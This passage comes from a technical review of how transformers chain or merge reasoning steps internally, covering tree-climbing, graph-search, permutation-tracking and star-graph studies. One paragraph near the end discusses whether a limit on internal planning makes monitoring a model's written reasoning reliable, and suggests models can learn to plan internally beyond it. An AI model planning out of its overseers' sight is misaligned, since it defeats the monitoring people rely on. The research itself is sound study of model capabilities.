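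These trends are based on seven depths and four widths, and depend on how the networks were trained. Liu, Ash and colleagues had earlier trained a six-layer network that averaged 98.8 per cent over 100 moves of the same kind, far more than the 23 moves expected from the line.

Merrill and Sabharwal also needed a curriculum. Their networks failed to learn the task when trained directly on long sequences, so they started with sequences of two moves, then four, and kept doubling. Wang and colleagues prove that training only on long examples can be impractical for a related task, in which k tables from the prompt alternate with k hidden tables that the network has to learn. A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can represent the solution. But a learner that sees only full-length examples and works from averages over its data, as gradient descent roughly does, needs either a number of examples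 or a running time that grows exponentially with k.

One badly wrong table makes the final answers almost unrelated to the correct ones, so the averages give hardly any indication of which other tables are right. Adding examples of length 1, 2, 4 and so on, either in order of difficulty or all at once, reduces the number of examples needed to a polynomial in k and the size of the tables.

Shorter chains can also be hard to learn, even when they fit easily into the network. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* reports that 12-layer networks learned to answer questions about stored facts. On the larger of two datasets, learning four-hop questions took 100 times as many training questions as learning two-hop ones. Starting the training with easier questions reduced this to five times as many.

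### Three ranges of chain length

For a network with L layers, these results give three ranges.

A transformer with L layers could follow a chain one hop at a time for up to about L hops, or a small multiple of that. It could also merge hops or guess, and correct answers alone don't show which it did, so the evidence has to come from inside the network. The four-hop networks just mentioned did follow the hops in order. Replacing the activity for the first intermediate entity had the most effect in the first layer, for the second entity in layers two and three, and for later entities in deeper layers.

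Between about L and 2^O(L) hops, a network with L layers is too shallow to follow the chain one hop at a time, but it can still merge hops exactly in parallel. For k-hop lookups in six layers, Sanford and colleagues' formula gives 31 hops as the upper end of this range. If a network is reliably correct in this range on tests that control for statistical cues and unintended short routes, a parallel shortcut is the best explanation.

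Beyond that range, we should expect errors, memorised answers or statistical shortcuts. The boundary isn't sharp, because a wider layer can join more than two blocks at once. For rearrangements of five objects, a table for joining two blocks has 3,600 entries, while a table for joining three has 216,000 but would reduce the number of rounds by more than a third.

For chains that are easy to merge, a deep network never reaches this last range. With 80 layers, the k-hop formula allows more hops than any prompt could contain. If such a network fails on a 200-hop chain, a lack of layers can't fully explain the failure, and training is the more likely cause.

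Other problems may have no middle range. Likely examples are rules with several conditions and, for decoders, the composition task of Chen and colleagues, where the query comes last. If a shallow network correctly answered very long chains of either kind, the most likely explanation would be some regularity in the test problems.

### Does merging count as backward chaining?

The best argument for keeping the name comes from the goal's own position, where the steps get longer but always go backwards. Each lookup there starts from the previous result and returns a real predecessor of the goal.

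A method can rely on finished segments and still count as chaining backwards, since people do the same when they work backwards. A mathematician who reduces a theorem to a known lemma doesn't prove the lemma again. Someone who plans a journey back from a nine o'clock appointment may treat a train ride with twelve stops as one step. On this view, the network also chains backwards, using segments it has just computed in the way the mathematician uses the lemma.

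The case against rests on how the network builds those segments. In the eight-hop example, the network has finished the segment from M back to S by the time G's position reaches M, and nothing connected that segment to the goal while it was being built. The same is true of every longer segment that G's position uses, because each must be ready when G's position reaches it. Merging is fast because the network joins links before establishing whether they are relevant to the goal.

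Merrill and Sabharwal's graph construction is an extreme case of this. The network computes whether each node can reach each other node, and uses the start and the goal only in the last layer, to look up one entry. Changing the goal would leave all the earlier joins unchanged, whereas in backward chaining the goal determines what to look up next.

I think the case against calling merging "backward chaining" is stronger. Backward chaining means repeatedly finding the step that must come immediately before, and merging does this only for single links before joining longer stretches. The name can still describe what happens at the goal's position. It is misleading for the network as a whole, because the goal affects which finished segments are used but not how they are built.

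An experiment can distinguish a network that merges segments from one that chains backwards. A network that merges should contain joined segments away from the goal's position, and these should stay the same when the question names a different goal. In a network that chains backwards, every result that spans more than one hop should depend on the goal.

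## What was found inside small transformers that find paths and track state

The six-layer network that Brinkmann and colleagues analysed chains backwards from the goal, one hop per layer, if the goal is at most five hops away. If the goal is further away, the network also merges in stretches of the path that other positions computed before the prompt named the goal.

### A network that climbs trees

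Brinkmann and colleagues generated random binary trees with 16 nodes. Each prompt lists a tree's 15 edges, then a leaf as the goal and the root as the starting point. The network has to write the path from the root to the goal, one node per forward pass.

As in the eight-hop example, only the path down from the root can fork. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that finding the path down therefore requires finding the path up first. To write the first node after the root, the network has to trace the path from the goal up to that node in a single forward pass. For each later node, the path it has to trace is shorter.

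The network had one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the complete path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees. The training set was a tiny fraction of all possible trees, so memorisation can't explain this accuracy.

One tree in the paper's appendix shows how hard the first choice can be. From the root, node 9, one branch runs through nodes 7, 8, 14, 4 and 3 to leaf 2. The other runs through 1, 5, 13, 15, 0, 6, 12 and 10 to the goal, leaf 11. At the root, the network has to choose between 7 and 1, and node 1 is eight hops back from the goal.

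#### Deduction heads

The first layer prepares for the climb by copying each edge's parent into the child's position and the goal into the last position. Brinkmann and colleagues checked this with linear probes, scored by F1, which is 1 when a probe finds everything it should with no false positives. At the child's position, the score for reading the whole edge rose from 0.11 before the first layer to 1.00 after it. At the parent's position it reached only 0.19, because the child comes later in the prompt.

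Brinkmann and colleagues call the attention heads in the later layers deduction heads. A deduction head finds the edge whose child is the node just retrieved and copies that edge's parent into the last position. Layers two to six can each do this once, so the network can climb at most L − 1 = 5 edges this way. In the example, the climb from 11 would pass through 10, 12, 6 and 0 and end at 15, three edges short of node 1. If the goal is closer, the remaining heads stop climbing.

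Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with causal scrubbing, which replaces a component's output with its output on a different input. The researcher picks an input on which, if the hypothesis is right, the output means the same thing. Here the hypothesis was that the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. They therefore paired trees that had the same node at that height and swapped the head's output between them. They scored the result as

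(loss after swapping − loss of random guessing) / (loss of the intact network − loss of random guessing)

so 100 per cent means that the swap did no harm. For paths of up to five hops, the score was close to 100 per cent for every head. On longer paths it stayed high for the heads in the first four layers, but swapping the outputs of the last two made the network confidently wrong.

This is good evidence of literal backward chaining for up to five hops. The last position retrieves the goal's ancestors in order, and each retrieval depends on the one before it. The network uses merging very little at this range.

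#### Register tokens

On longer paths, the network also climbs from nodes other than the goal. The first layer writes a node of the tree to each of several positions that the task no longer needs, such as commas or tokens whose content that layer also copies elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. The deduction heads then climb from each of these nodes exactly as they climb from the goal.

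The choice of starting node has little to do with the question. For example, position 36 starts from node 6 in most trees because the position's embedding happens to match the node's. It starts elsewhere if node 6 is a leaf or hasn't yet appeared in the prompt. The model does this work before the prompt names the goal, so the stored stretches can't depend on the goal. This independence from the goal distinguishes merging from backward chaining.

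After layer four, the last position and every register token have each climbed three edges. In the example, the last position has reached node 6. If a register token started from 6, it now holds 6, 0, 15 and 13, and copying that stretch takes the last position to 13 in one layer. Another stretch that includes 13, 5 and 1 would complete the climb in the sixth layer. If each of the last two layers adds one stored stretch, the network can cover about nine or ten hops. Doubling in every layer, as in the construction by Sanford and colleagues, would reach much further, but this network uses most of its layers to climb and merges stretches only at the end.

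Two experiments support this account. In one, a probe trained on the register tokens after layer four recovered the stored stretches with an F1 score of 92.82 out of 100. Brinkmann and colleagues had used the attention patterns to work out which stretches to expect, so the result confirms that attention had moved that information to the register tokens.

Another experiment replaced the register tokens' activity after layer four with activity from a different tree, but only at points where the network had to choose between several children. The replacement had no effect when the goal was up to four hops away, hardly any at five hops, and a large effect beyond that. Even for long paths, the network doesn't depend entirely on the stretches of path held in the register tokens, because it can also guess.

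#### A guess from one step ahead

The last two layers favour children of the current node that have children of their own. The goal is always a leaf, so any other leaf is a dead end. A probe could not identify the current node's children at all after layer four, but scored about 48 out of 100 after layer five and 98 after layer six.

The two heads do this by attending to every edge except those that leave the current node. Each of these edges lowers the score of its child and raises the score of its parent. For most inner nodes the two effects roughly cancel, while leaves elsewhere in the tree end up with lower scores. A child of the current node avoids the reduction, so its score rises overall if it has children of its own.

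This heuristic works well on long paths. In a tree with only 16 nodes, a long path leaves few nodes for side branches, so a wrong turn often leads straight to a leaf. It doesn't help with the first choice in the example, because 7 and 1 both have children.

Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the causal scrubbing but left the contributions of edges and register tokens in the last two layers untouched. They recovered most of the network's performance across the full range of trees. This result is consistent with their account, but it doesn't test what those contributions represent.

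#### One order of edges

Brinkmann and colleagues shuffled the edges for training, but analysed only prompts that list edges from the leaves up to the root. They report that other orders seem to produce similar mechanisms with different register tokens, though they looked at this only briefly.

The order of the edges should matter for register tokens, which can use only the edges before them, but not much for the climb at the last position, which can attend to the whole list. With leaves first, only positions late in the list can store stretches of path close to the root, and the register tokens in the published examples do sit near the end. If the prompt listed the root's edges first, register tokens could store these stretches much earlier, and the network might divide the work differently.

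### Merging at every node

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found a network that relies much more heavily on merging. They used directed graphs without cycles, in which a node can have several parents and several children. The network receives the edges, a start and a goal, and must name the next node on a route from the start to the goal. This task is equivalent to proof search with one-condition rules such as "if Alice is a mammal, then Alice has fur".

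The measure of difficulty was search distance, the number of steps a search from the start must look ahead to identify the right branch. If the goal is 20 steps away but every wrong branch ends after two, the search distance is two.

#### The effect of training data

The training graphs strongly affected what the networks learned. Graphs with randomly drawn edges usually had a search distance of one or two, and almost never had one above six. A network trained on them did badly at a distance of five, even though its training data included such cases.

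Saparov and colleagues therefore designed a "balanced" set, in which every search distance was equally common. They first laid out a chain from start to goal, then added other branches at least as long. They often added a chain of nodes leading into the start as well, because otherwise its lack of a parent would have been a unique cue to its identity. They also added nodes with several links, so that the number of links was only a weak cue.

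A six-layer network trained on 883 million balanced examples was almost perfect on all test sets, which included graphs with up to 41 nodes and search distances of up to 20. It had no causal mask, so every position could attend to every other. At one hop per layer, six layers can't cover 20 hops, even if the network searches from both ends.

#### Reconstructing the computation

Saparov and colleagues reconstructed what the network did on each of 2,000 inputs. They changed attention weights one at a time and kept those that affected the answer. For each remaining weight, they swapped node names or removed position information in the prompt to find which parts of the input it depended on. This let them trace which nodes' information had reached each position at each layer.

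In the trained networks, the position for each node accumulates a set of nodes reachable from it, or a set of nodes that can reach it. In each layer, the position attends to a node at the edge of its set and adds that node's set to its own. An input counted as explained if an unbroken series of these merges gave the last position a set containing every node on the route. Nearly all inputs met this test in the trained networks, but not in an untrained one.

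A step in a serial walk also seems to count as a merge under this definition, since it joins a long stretch to a single edge. The reconstruction alone therefore doesn't rule out a serial chain, but the network's success at distances far beyond its number of layers does.

The network often merged sets that were not the largest available. Saparov and colleagues explain that training did not push it to merge larger ones, because it had more layers than the largest graphs required. This may also be why a network trained on search distances of up to 12 succeeded at 13 and 14 but failed beyond that, having learned enough merging for its training data but not the general method.

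#### What fails as graphs grow

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each maximum graph size. As the maximum size increased, the share of networks that learned the task fell almost to zero.

They then kept the maximum at 31 nodes and made the networks larger. Larger networks got stuck at the same mediocre solution sooner, and size had no clear effect on how much training they needed to get past it. Decoders with rotary position embeddings had the same difficulty.

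Too little depth probably doesn't explain the failures, because a six-layer network could solve graphs with 41 nodes. The networks could have implemented the algorithm but often didn't learn it in training. Saparov and colleagues suggest that a curriculum or a different architecture might help, and they don't rule out that much larger models would succeed.

### Data beyond a network's depth

Training can also fail because some examples require more depth than the network has. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied networks that decide which nodes are connected in a graph with two-way edges. Their proofs use a simplified transformer that stores each layer's output separately instead of adding it to the residual stream.

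In this design, each layer can triple the distance covered. Suppose each node stores information about every node within r steps of it. Two nodes up to 2r apart have overlapping neighbourhoods, so one can attend to the other and copy its information, which reaches a further r steps. L layers therefore cover distances up to 3^L. Ye and colleagues prove that this is the exact limit for networks of this kind with no negative weights. In their experiments, two-layer networks were at least 99 per cent accurate up to distance 9 and three-layer networks up to distance 27, but not beyond.

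Training on graphs beyond this limit also affects what the network learns about easier ones. The network can't solve the harder graphs exactly, so training on them rewards the statistical shortcut of predicting that two nodes are connected if both have many neighbours. Ye and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on random graphs with 20 nodes, and it was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. But when a graph consisted of two separate chains of ten nodes, it almost never got all the pairs right, even though nodes in such a chain are at most nine steps apart. Removing graphs beyond the limit from the training data led both kinds of network to learn the exact method.

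Together with the results of Saparov and colleagues, this suggests that useful training problems fall in a narrow range. They must be hard enough that simple cues fail, but not so hard that the network lacks the depth to solve them.

Networks that find paths don't necessarily do so by chaining or merging. The network in *Spectral Journey* (2025) predicts shortest paths by comparing distances between learned representations of the edges, somewhat like using coordinates on a map. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) reports that decoders combine tokens into increasingly large pieces of a graph, layer by layer, but also memorise structures.

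### Tracking shuffled objects

Permutation tracking raises the same question of whether a network works step by step or joins segments, although it has no goal to chain backwards from. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to report the arrangement of three or five objects after each of 100 shuffles. Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, a small open model with 12 layers, pretrained on ordinary text.

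Before looking inside, they worked out what their measurements should look like for four possible methods:

- A sequential method applies one shuffle per layer.
- A constant-depth method, which is known for three objects, finishes after a fixed number of layers.
- An associative method is path merging applied to permutations.
- A parity-associative method first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, then finds the rest of the answer by merging.

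#### Probes and patching

Probes can show whether a network tracks shuffles one at a time or merges them. With 100 shuffles, a probe at layer six should read the correct arrangement at about 6 per cent of positions if each layer adds one shuffle, and at about 64 per cent if each layer doubles the number covered. Li and colleagues found that probe accuracy rose roughly exponentially with depth, which is consistent with merging.

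Their patching experiment tracked how the effect of the first shuffle moves through the network. They ran the network on a sequence with a different first shuffle, then restored the original activity at one layer for all positions up to a chosen one. The original answer returns if the restored positions include the one that now carries the first shuffle's effect. After three layers, this effect should have reached the fourth position if the method is sequential, moving one position per layer, and the eighth if it is associative. The measurements followed the associative method's exponential curve here too.

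Parity distinguishes the two remaining methods. In some networks, a probe could read parity from early layers, long before it could read the full arrangement. For three objects, the probe's probability for the correct arrangement reached about one third by about the second layer, as expected if only parity is known, because three of the six arrangements share each parity. When Li and colleagues patched the middle layers of these networks, they gave answers with the wrong parity.

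These networks also had attention heads that attended mainly to odd shuffles, which is necessary for counting them. In one network for three objects, the clearest such head preferred odd shuffles at 90 per cent of the sequence lengths tested. In a comparable network without the parity step, no head did so at more than 4 per cent of lengths.

#### Which method training finds

Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential or constant-depth method. A sequential method would have run out of layers after about 12 of the 100 shuffles. The constant-depth method for three objects would have fitted in the available layers, but the networks merged shuffles instead.

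Whether a network used the parity step depended partly on chance, since changing only the order of the training data could change the method it learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between plain merging and merging with the parity step, whether or not they had been trained on text first. Pythia models usually learned plain merging if they had been trained on text first, and usually added the parity step if they had not. Model size made little difference. Training a network to predict parity first made it use the parity step later.

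Plain merging usually worked on longer sequences. Networks with the parity step still got parity right at lengths where they got the full arrangement wrong. Such a network combines an exact calculation with a less reliable one, so there is no single answer to whether it really tracks the state.

Li and colleagues stress that matching the measurements expected from a method is necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses it. The networks may well do something more complicated that also produces these curves.

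### Telling a chain from merging and from a guess

These studies suggest four ways to find out how a network answers multi-hop questions. The table gives the expected results for a network with L layers, using the eight-hop example in which G follows from S through H, T, B, M, R, D and K.

| Measurement | One hop per layer | Merging | Statistical shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes that appear where the answer forms, layer by layer | H, then T, then B, then M | H, then T, then M, then S, or several new nodes at once | no regular order |
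| Layers needed for n hops | proportional to n | proportional to log n | no fixed relation to n |
| Effect of changing longer stretches stored at other positions | none | the answer changes | none |
| Where errors begin | after about L hops | after a number of hops that grows exponentially with L | where the cues mislead, at any length |

#### When each node becomes decodable

Probing every layer for every node on the path is the most direct way to see the order of events. In a pure doubling method, node B never has to appear where the answer forms, but in a method that accumulates sets, nodes B and M arrive in the same layer.

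Finding a node with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. In Brinkmann and colleagues' network, the register tokens still hold the same stretches as the written path nears the goal, but replacing them no longer affects the network's output.

A probe that finds nothing doesn't prove that the information is missing either. Some of Li and colleagues' merging networks output the correct arrangement, which determines parity, yet a linear probe could not read parity from their last layer.

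#### How the required depth grows

Training networks of different depths shows how many more steps each added layer lets them handle. In the lookup experiments of Sanford and colleagues, one extra layer doubled the number. In the permutation experiments of Merrill and Sabharwal, four times as many layers increased the number about thirteenfold. If each layer handled a fixed number of steps, the increase would have been only fourfold.

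This test compares whole networks, so it doesn't identify the method a network uses on a particular question. It would miss a network that chains over short distances and merges over long ones, as the tree-climbing network does. It also needs a wide range of depths, because a straight line and a logarithmic curve look similar over three or four points. If a deeper network fails to learn the task, the test will make extra depth seem less useful than it is.

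#### Whether other positions matter

Replacing activity at positions away from the goal tests whether the network uses segments computed there. But a serial chain also reads the individual edges stored at those positions, so destroying those edges would break either method. Brinkmann and colleagues avoided this problem because their register tokens held no edges that the main climb needed.

When no such spare positions exist, the replacement should keep the edge and change only what lies further back. In the eight-hop example, we could run the network on a second prompt in which K follows from Y instead of S. We would then copy the activity at M's position, at a layer where M's path has already reached its end, into the original run. M follows from R in both prompts, so a network that chains one hop at a time would read only R from the copied activity and continue to S, while one that merges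 segments would use the finished segment and end at Y.

An effect shows that the network uses something at that position, but not how the network computed it. Mixing activity from two prompts may also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Finding no effect is weak evidence too, because a second mechanism may supply the answer, as the one-step guess sometimes does in the tree-climbing network.

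#### How errors change past the limit

A network that can't follow a chain to the end still has to give an answer, and its mistakes can show how it chose that answer. The tree-climbing network tends to choose children that aren't leaves, and the networks of Ye and colleagues tend to choose nodes with many neighbours. When the parity-associative networks of Li and colleagues fail on long sequences, their answers can still have the right parity.

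Such preferences show up only if the test contains cases where the cue gives the wrong answer. The neighbour-counting network looked almost perfect on random graphs. Testing it on two separate chains revealed its reliance on counting, because every node in the middle of a chain has two neighbours, whether or not it is connected to the node in question.

The length at which errors begin is harder to interpret. The networks of Li and colleagues began to fail near the length of their training sequences. The six-layer network that Saparov and colleagues trained on search distances of up to 12 failed at distances from 15 onwards, but the same architecture reached 20 after training on longer distances. Neither limit came from depth alone. To attribute a limit to depth, researchers would have to keep the training lengths fixed and show that the limit changes when they add or remove layers.

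## How many unwritten steps large networks have been shown to take

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, to work backwards from a goal without writing anything down, and it learned to cover four hops. The model has 64 layers, so at one hop per layer it has room for about sixty hops in one forward pass, and merging would let it cover far more.

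### Star graphs

Xu and colleagues used star graphs, in which k branches of equal length run out from a central node. For example, the branches from node 7 might be 7–2–9–4, 7–5–1–8 and 7–3–6–0. Given node 8 as the target, the network has to name node 5, the first node on the way there. The prompt lists the nine edges in random order, and the nodes are numbered at random.

Nodes 2, 5 and 3, next to the source, each have two links and start a branch of three nodes, so a network that uses only this information will be right one time in three. A search forward from 7 has to keep track of all three branches, while a search back from 8 follows a single path through 1 to 5.

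Xu and colleagues count each of the m edges from the source to the target as a planning step. The walk back from the target can stop at the source's neighbour, so it takes m − 1 hops. Their "three steps" are two hops in the sense used here, and their "five steps" are four. They left out graphs with m = 2, where the answer is the node next to the target.

Each network was trained on graphs with a single k and a single m, with only the correct first node as its target. Training therefore gives no credit for partial progress. If the answer lies four hops back, a network that has learned to go back two still has to guess.

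The table shows the longest paths that each network learned. Xu and colleagues tried graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches.

| Network | Training examples per setting | Longest path learned (m) | Hops back to the answer | Numbers of branches solved at that length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 8 layers | 100,000 | 3 | 2 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | 2 | all |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | 3 | all |
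| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | 3 | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 4 | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 4 | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

The networks in the table were either close to perfect or no better than guessing in nearly every setting. The gaps in the last column don't follow the difficulty of the graphs. For example, GPT-4o learned paths of five edges with ten branches but not with four. This looks more like luck in training than a firm limit, and another run might have filled some of the gaps. But at six edges, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B failed with every number of branches.

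Neither the size of the graph nor the number of layers explains the failures. GPT-4o couldn't learn a graph with two branches of six nodes, which has 13 nodes, but it easily learned a larger one with ten branches of three nodes. Xu and colleagues also trained small transformers with 16 and 32 layers, and these got no further than the one with eight. More attention heads and wider vectors didn't help either.

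The amount of training data varied widely, mostly because of cost, so the table doesn't rank the models fairly. Xu and colleagues can't rule out that more data would raise the limit, but they doubt it because performance drops from perfect to chance when the path grows by one edge.

### What "above chance" means

OpenAI doesn't let outsiders fine-tune GPT-5.4, so the model had to solve the graphs from a prompt alone, with its hidden reasoning switched off. It reached paths of seven edges, or six hops back, when given three solved examples, and five edges without examples. Both figures are weaker evidence than they seem because of how Xu and colleagues define capacity.

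They first convert accuracy into a skill score,

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect record. A model has "latent planning capacity" at a given path length if its skill is higher than guessing would plausibly produce, for at least one number of branches. The significance level is strict, at one in 100,000. But GPT-5.4 faced only 100 test graphs per setting, and with ten branches 26 correct answers out of 100 are enough to pass. A model can therefore have the capacity and still be wrong most of the time. With examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4's average skill was 0.82 at five edges and 0.63 at six.

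The same rule can make a model look worse than it is. Under this rule, GPT-5.4 without examples fails at six edges, but with ten branches its skill score corresponds to 25 correct answers, one short of the threshold. Over all five numbers of branches, the published scores add up to about 207 correct answers out of 500, more than seven standard deviations above the 138 or so expected from guessing. The model's five-edge ceiling without examples therefore depends on testing each number of branches separately, and it would be more accurate to say that it handles six edges unreliably.

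Xu and colleagues tested a version from March 2026, so their figures don't cover later models.

### Evidence of a walk back from the target

For the small transformer, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the last position's attention to the edges fell on edges between the target and the source. With k branches, this share would be 1/k if the network spread its attention evenly. It was almost exactly 1/k in networks that had failed to learn, for instance 0.20 with five branches. In networks that had learned paths of three edges, it was well above 1/k with three or more branches.

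The attention maps for four and five branches also show shallow layers attending to the target and deeper layers attending to edges progressively closer to the source. The maps for two branches don't show this pattern. Xu and colleagues suggest that the network may instead follow one branch outwards and choose the other if the first doesn't reach the target.

This is reasonable evidence of backward chaining over two hops. It's weaker than Brinkmann and colleagues' evidence for their tree-climbing network, because Xu and colleagues looked at attention weights but didn't test whether changing them changed the answer.

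For the large models, the evidence comes from their mistakes on paths longer than those in their training data. In 95 per cent of its errors, Qwen2.5-7B output a node that was on the correct branch but was not the first one. It had learned paths of three edges, so always going back two hops from the goal would produce this error. Larger models made fewer mistakes of this kind and more of other kinds. Xu and colleagues suspect that these models learn several methods at once.

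None of this shows that GPT-5.4 takes six serial steps to follow six hops. Three rounds of merging would also be enough, and we can't tell from its answers which method it uses.

### What a network can represent and what training finds

After training only on paths of five edges, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o still did better than chance on paths of eight, which require tracing back seven hops. *The Depth Ceiling* reports in its main text that GPT-4o succeeded four edges beyond its training length, which would be nine, but its abstract gives eight as the maximum. Models trained directly on paths of six, seven or eight edges never did better than chance. Their layers could evidently carry out at least part of the computation, but training on the final answer alone did not teach the models to do it.

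During training, a network first learns to name some neighbour of the source, which brings its accuracy up to the level of guessing. It then either quickly reaches almost perfect accuracy or starts to memorise its training graphs. The lack of gradual improvement in between is what one would expect from an all-or-nothing signal.

As a control, Xu and colleagues let the models write out the nodes from the target back to the answer. The large models learned this within about 20 training updates and were almost perfect even on paths of 20 edges. The small transformer also mostly succeeded, though it failed on some graphs with many branches.

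They then removed the written nodes from the small transformer's training answers one by one, so that it had to do more and more of the walk internally. With two branches, it could then handle paths of up to six edges, twice the length it had managed with ordinary training. With more branches, it still failed beyond three edges. Xu and colleagues attribute that failure to the network's small size, only 1.6 million parameters.

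The difference between being able to represent a method and finding it in training also explains an earlier, more negative result. In 2024, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan introduced star graphs as a test and reported that ordinary next-token training failed on them completely. Their networks had to write the whole path from the source. During training, a network is given the correct path so far, so once it has node 5 in the example, it can find node 1 by copying the next link and ignoring the target. This works for every node except the first, which leaves very little in the training data to teach the network to work backwards from the target. Xu and colleagues asked only for the first node and included shorter paths, which Bachmann and Nagarajan had not examined.

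At the other extreme, Saparov and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of short and long searches, and these networks handled distances of up to 20. A network that has learned to go back two hops can already solve some of the examples in such a mixture, and can extend the method to three.

Xu and colleagues argue that their ceiling supports monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, since a model that can't plan far internally has to write its plans down. Their results support this for problems of a single length with only the answer supervised. But ordinary training data contains problems of many lengths, and that mixture helped the networks of Saparov and colleagues. GPT-5.4 also got further without any training on star graphs than GPT-4o did with it, so there must be other ways to learn internal planning than the one Xu and colleagues tested.

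### Two-hop questions about facts

Star graphs put every fact in the prompt, but many questions people ask a language model require facts stored in its weights. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin" in one forward pass.

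To see how the model got from Dallas to Austin, researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of it using features, which are units that tend to respond to one recognisable concept. A feature for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these, together with features for "capital", promoted "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the model itself and activated those for California, its output changed to "Sacramento". This establishes two lookups, with the second depending on the result of the first. The model also used a direct association from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route.

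Such associations make accuracy hard to interpret. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" may have appeared together so often in training that a model can answer without using the year or the Olympics. The researchers therefore removed questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training. On the remaining questions, the best models combined facts they knew about 80 per cent of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5 per cent of the time when it was a year.

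Invented facts are a stricter test because no training text can have linked them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. Without writing out any steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with one learned before the experiment.

The failure may come from where the facts are stored. It can't come from a shortage of layers, since a network with dozens of them has plenty for two hops. A layer can supply a fact only if its weights contain it, so if the second fact is stored below the layer where the first lookup finishes, the computation has already passed it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier studies consistent with this explanation, in which a model retrieved the intermediate entity correctly but its higher layers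 often didn't use it. Facts from pretraining may be stored in more places than facts from brief fine-tuning, which would explain why one familiar fact is enough.

Small models have trouble even when the prompt contains both facts. In a test from *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt gives three people's birth years, then introduces three more people, each born in the same year as one of the first three. If Bob was born in 1962 and Dora in the same year as Bob, the model has to say when Dora was born. None of the models tested, with up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reliably beat the one in three expected from guessing. Qwen3-8B did barely better than guessing on star graphs with an answer two hops back, until fine-tuning made it perfect. This too suggests that small models have enough layers for two hops but don't usually learn to combine facts in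 this way from ordinary text.

It's also uncertain whether large models take the hops in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the common assumption that models work through the hops of a two-, three- or four-hop question layer by layer, in sequence. If the final answer becomes readable at an earlier layer than the intermediate answer, the model probably didn't derive the final answer from it, even if both are correct.

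### Do harder questions use more layers?

A network that follows a chain hop by hop should use more layers on longer chains. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found no sign of this in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network changed the current prediction but had little effect on how the network processed later tokens. The second half seems mainly to adjust the probabilities of the next word.

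To compare easy and hard questions, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score,

d = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l

where e_l measures how strongly layer l affects later layers and later tokens. The score is the average layer number, weighted by importance. It stayed flat as the number of hops in factual questions increased, and as mathematics problems went from easy to hard.

This is weak evidence against hop-by-hop chaining over short distances. Two extra hops might need two extra layers, which would hardly shift an average taken across 80 layers. If the network merges hops, going from two hops to four takes only one more round of merging. The score also measures effects on later tokens, so it could miss a chain that a network completes at the position where it gives its answer.

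Other measurements by Csordás and colleagues are harder to dismiss. In arithmetic problems with several operations, erasing the model's information about a number at any layer up to about the middle hurt the answer equally, whether the number came early or late in the problem. If the model had worked through the operations one by one, it would have needed the later numbers for more layers than the earlier ones. They also found that the layers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model corresponded best to the layers at the same relative depth in a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The larger model seems to spread the same computation over more layers instead of adding new stages at the end.

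Networks trained from scratch on mathematics used more depth for later steps of a calculation. Fine-tuning Llama on mathematics mostly didn't have this effect. So transformers can learn to use their layers this way, but ordinary pretraining doesn't seem to encourage it.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* found some signs of pretrained models using more layers for longer problems. It tested them on family stories with two to ten hops, reading out the answer each layer would give if it were the last. In some larger models, such as Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on short stories began to rise several layers before accuracy on long ones. There was little difference in smaller models, but a clearer one in models fine-tuned on the stories. With longer stories, models also began to pass information between words at earlier layers.

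A correct word read from an early layer may just be a common word. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that the top guesses in early layers are mostly common words, which later layers replace as they take in the context. The final layers can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, the answers read from intermediate layers were right for up to half of the ten-hop stories, but those from the final layer were right for only 10 per cent, possibly because the prompts didn't match the format the model was trained on.

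Even correct answers on ten-hop stories don't show that a network took ten serial steps. If Gregory is Kenneth's son, Jim is Gregory's son and Juan is Jim's brother, then Juan is Kenneth's grandson. One can find this answer by noting that the story goes down two generations and ends with a male. Counting generations is a sum, which a network can compute in very few layers. The count and the last person's sex together narrow 14 possible answers down to a few.

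### Planning back from a rhyme

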